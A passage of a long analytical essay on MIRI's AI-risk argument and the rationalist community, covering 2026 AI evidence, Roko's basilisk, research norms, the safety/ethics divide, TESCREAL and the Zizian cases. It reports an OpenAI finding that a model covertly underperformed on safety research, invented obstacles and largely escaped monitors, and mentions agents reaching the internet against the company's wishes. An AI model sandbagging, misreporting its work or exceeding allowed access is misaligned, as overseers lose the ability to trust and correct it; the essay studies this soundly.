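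Thorstad's and Gallow's papers are only partly relevant to the book. If Thorstad is right, people have more time, which MIRI wants anyway. Gallow studied random goals, while the book is about goals produced by training. Müller and Cannon's challenge is closer to the book's subject, since a machine that absorbs much human moral thinking in training might also act on it.

### What AI in late 2026 can tell us

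New evidence ought to help resolve the dispute, because the two sides mostly disagree about how the world works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of the guests' 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The researchers found that the two sides rarely disagreed about present facts and differed mainly over forecasts and causes. Podcast guests aren't a sample of experts, but the philosophers' disagreements look much the same.

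The intelligence explosion is the easiest premise to check. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. One unusually good model after two years of steady growth is not an explosion, though it could be the start of one. The index also has the problem Chalmers described, since a steady rise in points might correspond to accelerating growth on another scale.

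Google DeepMind's experience supports Thorstad more directly. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the company's production code in October 2026, but the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which is the sort of bottleneck Thorstad predicted. One of the company's new models scored above trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

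But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be doing a growing share of the research while further progress gets harder, leaving the overall rate almost unchanged. Chipmakers similarly needed ever more researchers to sustain Moore's law. Kavukcuoglu's remark might also describe a change that had only just begun, and an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement. The proportionality thesis has not yet had a real test, because people still direct much of the research.

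OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) bears on the goals AI systems acquire in training. It reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when the work was presented as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

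This supports the book's claim that training can produce behaviour its designers didn't intend. It also partly supports Müller and Cannon, because a capable system seems to have weighed moral considerations against its instructions. OpenAI linked the drop in performance to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. But the model hid what it was doing, so people may not be able to trust or correct a machine even if it thinks about ethics. Häggström could add that the model's ethics came from its training and might have been different with other training.

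The finding is also evidence about how much people can learn from weaker systems. OpenAI caught the behaviour before it did serious harm, as Christiano would expect. But the company's monitors mostly missed it, and a more capable model might hide it better, which worries MIRI.

It is much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. A model that quietly does bad work on tasks it objects to isn't gathering resources or protecting itself from shutdown. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet against the company's wishes are stronger evidence, but we would need to know whether they were seeking access for its own sake, to complete a task, or to gain lasting control. And no current system can show how a machine would behave if it could take over.

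## What social scientists, journalists and members say of the community, 2015 to 2026

Nobody can yet test the whole argument for AI catastrophe, so outsiders often judge it by the people who make it. In January 2015 *Harper's Magazine* published a long report by Sam Frank on the people around MIRI and CFAR, whom its subtitle called "apocalyptic libertarians". The label suits some, but in the 2024 census more of LessWrong's readers chose "liberal" than "libertarian". The British journalist Tom Chivers wrote a friendlier portrait, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). A rationalist had told him he didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age, and Chivers wanted to know why a sane and pleasant person would believe this. He found the community odd but sincere, and he didn't think it was a cult. Both writers describe well how rationalists talk and live, but their accounts give readers little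 help in judging whether rationalists are right about AI.

### Roko's basilisk

The story outsiders repeat most often about LessWrong is Roko's basilisk. In a July 2010 post, Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wanted people to have built it sooner, since every day of delay would cost lives. It might therefore punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not done all they could to help. The threat could work only on people who had thought about it, because nobody else could respond to it. Reading the post therefore supposedly put you in danger, which is why it was named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

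The argument is bad. Once the machine exists, it gains nothing by punishing people, since that can't change how soon they built it. It would have a reason to punish only if it followed a fixed policy of punishing, and only if people today could foresee that policy and would give in to it. The machine has no reason to threaten someone who wouldn't give in, and under FDT people should refuse an accurate blackmailer for the same reason. One can also imagine other machines that would punish people for helping the first.

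Yudkowsky replied furiously, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for years. The ban did much more than the argument to make the basilisk famous. He later explained that he had not believed the argument, but did not want people to spread an idea that could hurt readers if somebody found a version that worked. There are only a few reports of people having nightmares or feeling anxious, which is slight evidence for the panic that some journalists described.

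Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible rewards and punishments are infinite. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she treated the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. LessWrong's readers are mostly atheists, yet one of them had imagined an all-powerful judge who punishes people for what they did before it existed. The comparison is apt, and it helps explain why the basilisk fails, since a standard objection to Pascal is that some other god might punish you for believing in Pascal's. It fits MIRI's main argument less well, because the superintelligence MIRI fears doesn't judge anybody and would kill people mostly because they were in its way.

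Singler later worked with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan on *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), a study of two long conversations in which Shanahan had coaxed Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus into discussing its own consciousness and the end of the world. They looked for the sources of the model's imagery in scripture, science fiction and online communities. The prompt that opened the first conversation came from a LessWrong post. Shanahan and Singler point out that one can trace where such language comes from without settling the philosophical questions it raises. Likewise, finding religious themes on LessWrong doesn't refute the views expressed there.

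### A field outside the universities

Ahmed and colleagues described in *First Monday* in 2024 how the community's ideas reach people who have never heard of it. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined the web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions that hold this group together. In their example, a computer science student joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. She still gets her ideas about safety from the forums, and by then journalists and governments have started taking advice from the same people. Grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation sped this process up in 2022, and the network survived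 his bankruptcy.

Some of the prizes rewarded disagreement. The foundation offered up to $1.5 million for essays that would change its estimates of AI risk. But the sponsor still chooses the question and has a large say in which answers count as persuasive. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community produces and spreads its claims, and their findings don't establish whether those claims are true.

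According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the main gain from working outside universities was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Researchers can instead post results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and get replies quickly. They may also lose less than expected by skipping peer review, because unpaid and overworked computer science reviewers increasingly leave the reviewing to chatbots. Nonprofits could also work on alignment when federal agencies had little interest in funding it.

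The drawback was that fewer strangers checked the work. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not submitting to ordinary conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering old methods, much as Schwarz complained that FDT's inventors had overlooked Fisher and Gauthier. Members' friends, colleagues, partners and funders also overlap. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

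Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as an attack by outsiders. Academics are also partly to blame for the separation. Krueger says that until recently most of them wrote off alignment as "very fringe", and the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. A researcher who expects that reception has a good reason to publish elsewhere, though a weaker one now that the subject has become popular in computer science departments.

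One group of critics fears that research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, will repeat the mistakes of people who studied language in apes fifty years ago. Those researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. The critics note that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of people who already expected AI to be dangerous. People who don't share that expectation should therefore check the results.

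Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, tried to find out how often anyone does. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed the limits of their results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. For zero cases out of n, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval he used is

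z² ÷ (n + z²) = 3.84 ÷ (10 + 3.84) ≈ 28%

where z is 1.96. So the practice could still exist in about a quarter of such papers. The test is also harsh, because a paper usually comes out before anyone else could have replicated it, and Navaie has no figure for other fields to compare it with. And alignment papers come from companies and universities as well as from rationalists, so the result is not a verdict on LessWrong.

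Navaie proposes eight rules. Researchers would, for example, announce their hypotheses in advance, report failures, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Some of this should appeal to rationalists, since he lists prediction markets among the ways to reward doubt and cites Robin Hanson for them. His rule on secrecy would have been harder for MIRI to follow. Anyone who withholds results would have to list what they are withholding and why, offer some route to access, and say when they will reconsider. MIRI explained its secrecy in 2018 but gave outsiders no way to examine the private work.

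### Safety and ethics

Many academics who worry about AI work in a field separate from AI safety, usually called AI ethics. They study harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, and who should be held responsible. The two fields have long disagreed. People in AI ethics say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from the people AI is hurting now, while people in AI safety say that demands for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

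Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the two fields are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those containing any of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers. Judging by the keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609 about both. They then mapped the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people from the same field.

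They also compared the real network with copies in which they had shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random:

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of safety and ethics authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

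The first row is good evidence of a moderate gap. Roytburg and Miller put more weight on the other two rows, and conclude that the connection between the fields depends dangerously on a few people. But almost any research network depends on a few prolific authors for its connections, and the figures in those rows are nearly as high with random labels, so most of this dependence comes from the structure of the network.

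The 83.1% should also be read with caution, because each author's label comes from that author's papers. Writing a safety paper together therefore makes two people more alike in the data, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields. It is hard to tell whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart or just two specialties without similar figures for other pairs of fields, such as computer vision and speech recognition. These conferences have as much research on ethics as on safety, which is one piece of evidence against the charge of distraction, but the counts don't measure funding or whom governments listen to.

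The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the name "AI safety" should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They say most people in the field would agree if asked, but in practice often treat it as the study of catastrophes. Their examples include a statement by MIRI, the Alignment Forum's stated reason for existing, and Ahmed and colleagues' description of practitioners as people "interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events". Other researchers treat the field as a branch of engineering, which would exclude Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments because they use no engineering methods.

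The definition matters because it affects who gets grants, who reads whom, and whom politicians invite as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on bias and privacy in the same conversations as researchers on extinction, with everyone's proposals judged on their merits. This seems right, and it would expose the community's arguments to more people who don't already accept them. But it wouldn't settle the quarrel over priorities, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will still rank the same proposals very differently from someone who puts it near zero.

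### TESCREAL, and whether an idea's origins matter

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres have made the harshest academic attack on the community's ideas. In another 2024 *First Monday* article, they used the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope to remake human beings with technology, bring about a superintelligence or spread through space. Gebru and Torres argue that all seven share members, funders and a dream of technological utopia. They trace that dream to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They think the same dream is why companies are trying to build AGI. They would prefer AI systems built for a specific purpose, because engineers can test whether those work safely.

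Gebru and Torres have part of the history right. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, replied with Eli Sennesh that the acronym TESCREAL works like a conspiracy theory, because it presents quarrelling movements with very different politics as a single plot. The most obvious split is over AI, where MIRI wants governments to ban superintelligence and other people under the same label are racing to build it. Gebru and Torres answer that both camps expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction. They are partly right, since MIRI also hopes that humanity will build superintelligence one day. But the label is little help to a politician choosing between a ban and a race, because it covers supporters of both.

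Even if the whole history were correct, it would not show that the argument for AI risk is wrong. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. Whether a machine with almost any goal would seek resources depends on facts about machines and goals, so Gallow could examine the question without asking who thought of it first.

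Origins do matter when the evidence for a claim is that many people believe it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a thoughtful person is twice as likely to accept an argument if it is sound as if it isn't. If ten people judge it independently and all accept it, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of

2¹⁰ = 1,024

If only one of ten people judged the claim and the other nine took that person's word for it, the odds only double. Ahmed and colleagues' findings suggest that agreement within AI safety is often closer to this case, though few people simply take someone's word. An argument's origins can also reveal the values it assumes. No experiment can show that a future of digital minds spread across the galaxy would be good, and it is fair to ask who finds it attractive and who would have no place in it. But this objection applies to the utopia, and someone with no interest in utopia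 can still want to avoid extinction.

### Leverage Research and the Zizians

The worst claims about the community concern small groups on its edges. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, August 2025), Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups seem to have done no harm. Brennan, a self-described rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been connected with such groups, and others who remembered the community's early years. Some interviewees were Brennan's former partners. Brennan's closeness to the interviewees got them to talk, but it may also have affected which people Brennan reached and how Brennan judged them.

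Leverage Research was an independent organization that tried to develop a complete theory of the mind. Its members charted how one another's beliefs and goals fitted together, and used a technique called belief reporting, in which a person resolves to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe. Someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship, although the report might have reflected only a moment's irritation. When the theory proved incomplete, members turned to bodywork and occult practices. They began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental habits that spread from person to person, and some came to take the occult literally. The organization eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

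Brennan's interviewees described groups in which people broke each other down in hours-long sessions, and the person leading the session might be having panic attacks too. They did not blame any one leader. These are former insiders' recollections, and no court has tested them. Brennan also describes Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader is accused of rape.

The Zizians are a loose group around Jack LaSota, who goes by Ziz and wrote a blog that some rationalists read. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes six deaths that authorities link to the group. One member died in 2022 during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California, and Lind was later killed. Rita and Richard Zajko were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home on the last night of 2022. In January 2025 a shootout on a Vermont highway killed the border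 agent David Maland and another member of the group.

The table lists the main accusations and the latest reported stage of each case. All are charges or allegations, not findings of guilt.

| Accused | Accusation | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering Maland | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |
| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents | Charged in June 2026; she denies it |
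| Michelle Zajko | Providing the gun that killed Maland | Charged |
| LaSota | Possessing a gun illegally as a fugitive, a federal charge in Maryland | Preparing to represent herself, November 2026 |
| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs, state charges in Maryland | Charges pending in June 2026 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murdering Lind | Under arrest by August 2025 |

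The U.S. Department of Justice announced that prosecutors had filed formal notice that they would seek the death penalty for Youngblut, and WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) reported her not-guilty plea that September. ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) reports that Zajko is charged with first-degree murder. The prosecutor believes she had help and doesn't claim to know that she fired the gun herself. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. By June, a judge in the federal gun case had approved an evaluation of LaSota's mental competence. On November 12, Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reported that LaSota would represent herself. Her lawyers say that she rejects the name "Zizian"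 and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

### Brennan's explanation

Many academics who study abusive groups treat a group's beliefs as an excuse and look for the real cause in isolation, exhaustion or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause in their groups. In Brennan's account, the Sequences seem to promise an art of thinking that will make readers brilliant and happy and let them help save the world. This promise appeals most to people with serious problems. When some of them find that ordinary rationalists have no such art, they look for someone who claims to have it.

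Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which includes a willingness to break rules in pursuit of a goal. Both make matters worse. Most people are protected from their mistaken theories because they don't act on them. Distrust of experts removes another protection. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, said of rationalists, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

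Brennan says that the Zizians resorted to violence because they believed a version of decision theory under which you should always escalate when threatened. The evidence is that they had argued for the theory for years, and that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog. Brennan also calls any account of the group's inner life speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. No court has yet decided what Snyder did or why.

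MIRI's decision theory does not imply the doctrine Brennan describes. Let p be the chance that someone threatens you if you are the kind of person who gives in, and q the chance if you are the kind who fights. Let C be the cost of giving in and L the cost of a fight. Fighting is the better policy only if

q × L < p × C

This can hold against a blackmailer who studies her victims and leaves the stubborn ones alone, because q is then tiny. But a police officer who stops a car has no idea whether the driver will shoot, so q is about the same as p, and L may be life in prison or death. Under FDT, the driver should then give in. FDT does resemble the doctrine in sometimes requiring people to accept ruin now for the sake of a policy. Someone who learned that part and skipped the arithmetic could persuade themselves to accept ruin even where FDT advises against it.

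Brennan's best evidence comes from Leverage, whose researchers lived together and socialized mainly with one another. Leverage also moved people who were a poor fit from one research group to another. Yet the groups with a practical task, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while those that spent ten hours at a time examining each other's minds did not. Benton House, an early rationalist group house, fits the same pattern. One resident, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he believed the future depended on what he did. He learned to program there and became less depressed. Troubled people may have chosen the introspective groups, but the comparison still suggests that a belief in high stakes does less damage when people have work that can visibly fail.

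Fear of AI adds to the pressure, because people who think humanity may soon die and that their depression stops them from helping may put up with almost anything that promises to fix it. Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, since a large enough benefit seems to justify any harm done to achieve it. Brennan advises people to keep friends outside the community, to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to be more suspicious of an argument the longer it gets, especially if it concludes in favor of hurting someone. Brennan also says the community should be honest about how few people will find jobs in AI safety, and should talk more about things people must not do however good the argument for them seems. Yudkowsky had argued for such rules in 2008 in the Sequences, so the groups that went wrong had a warning in the community's own core texts.

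Not all members think the community is unusually dysfunctional. Several told Brennan about groups that had helped them, and even a former member of Black Lotus remembered discovering there that he could run a team of a dozen people. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else and that their disasters are just more interesting to read about. That could be right, but nobody has measured how often rationalist groups harm people compared with churches, start-ups or political movements of a similar size, and doing so would be hard because the community has no clear boundary.
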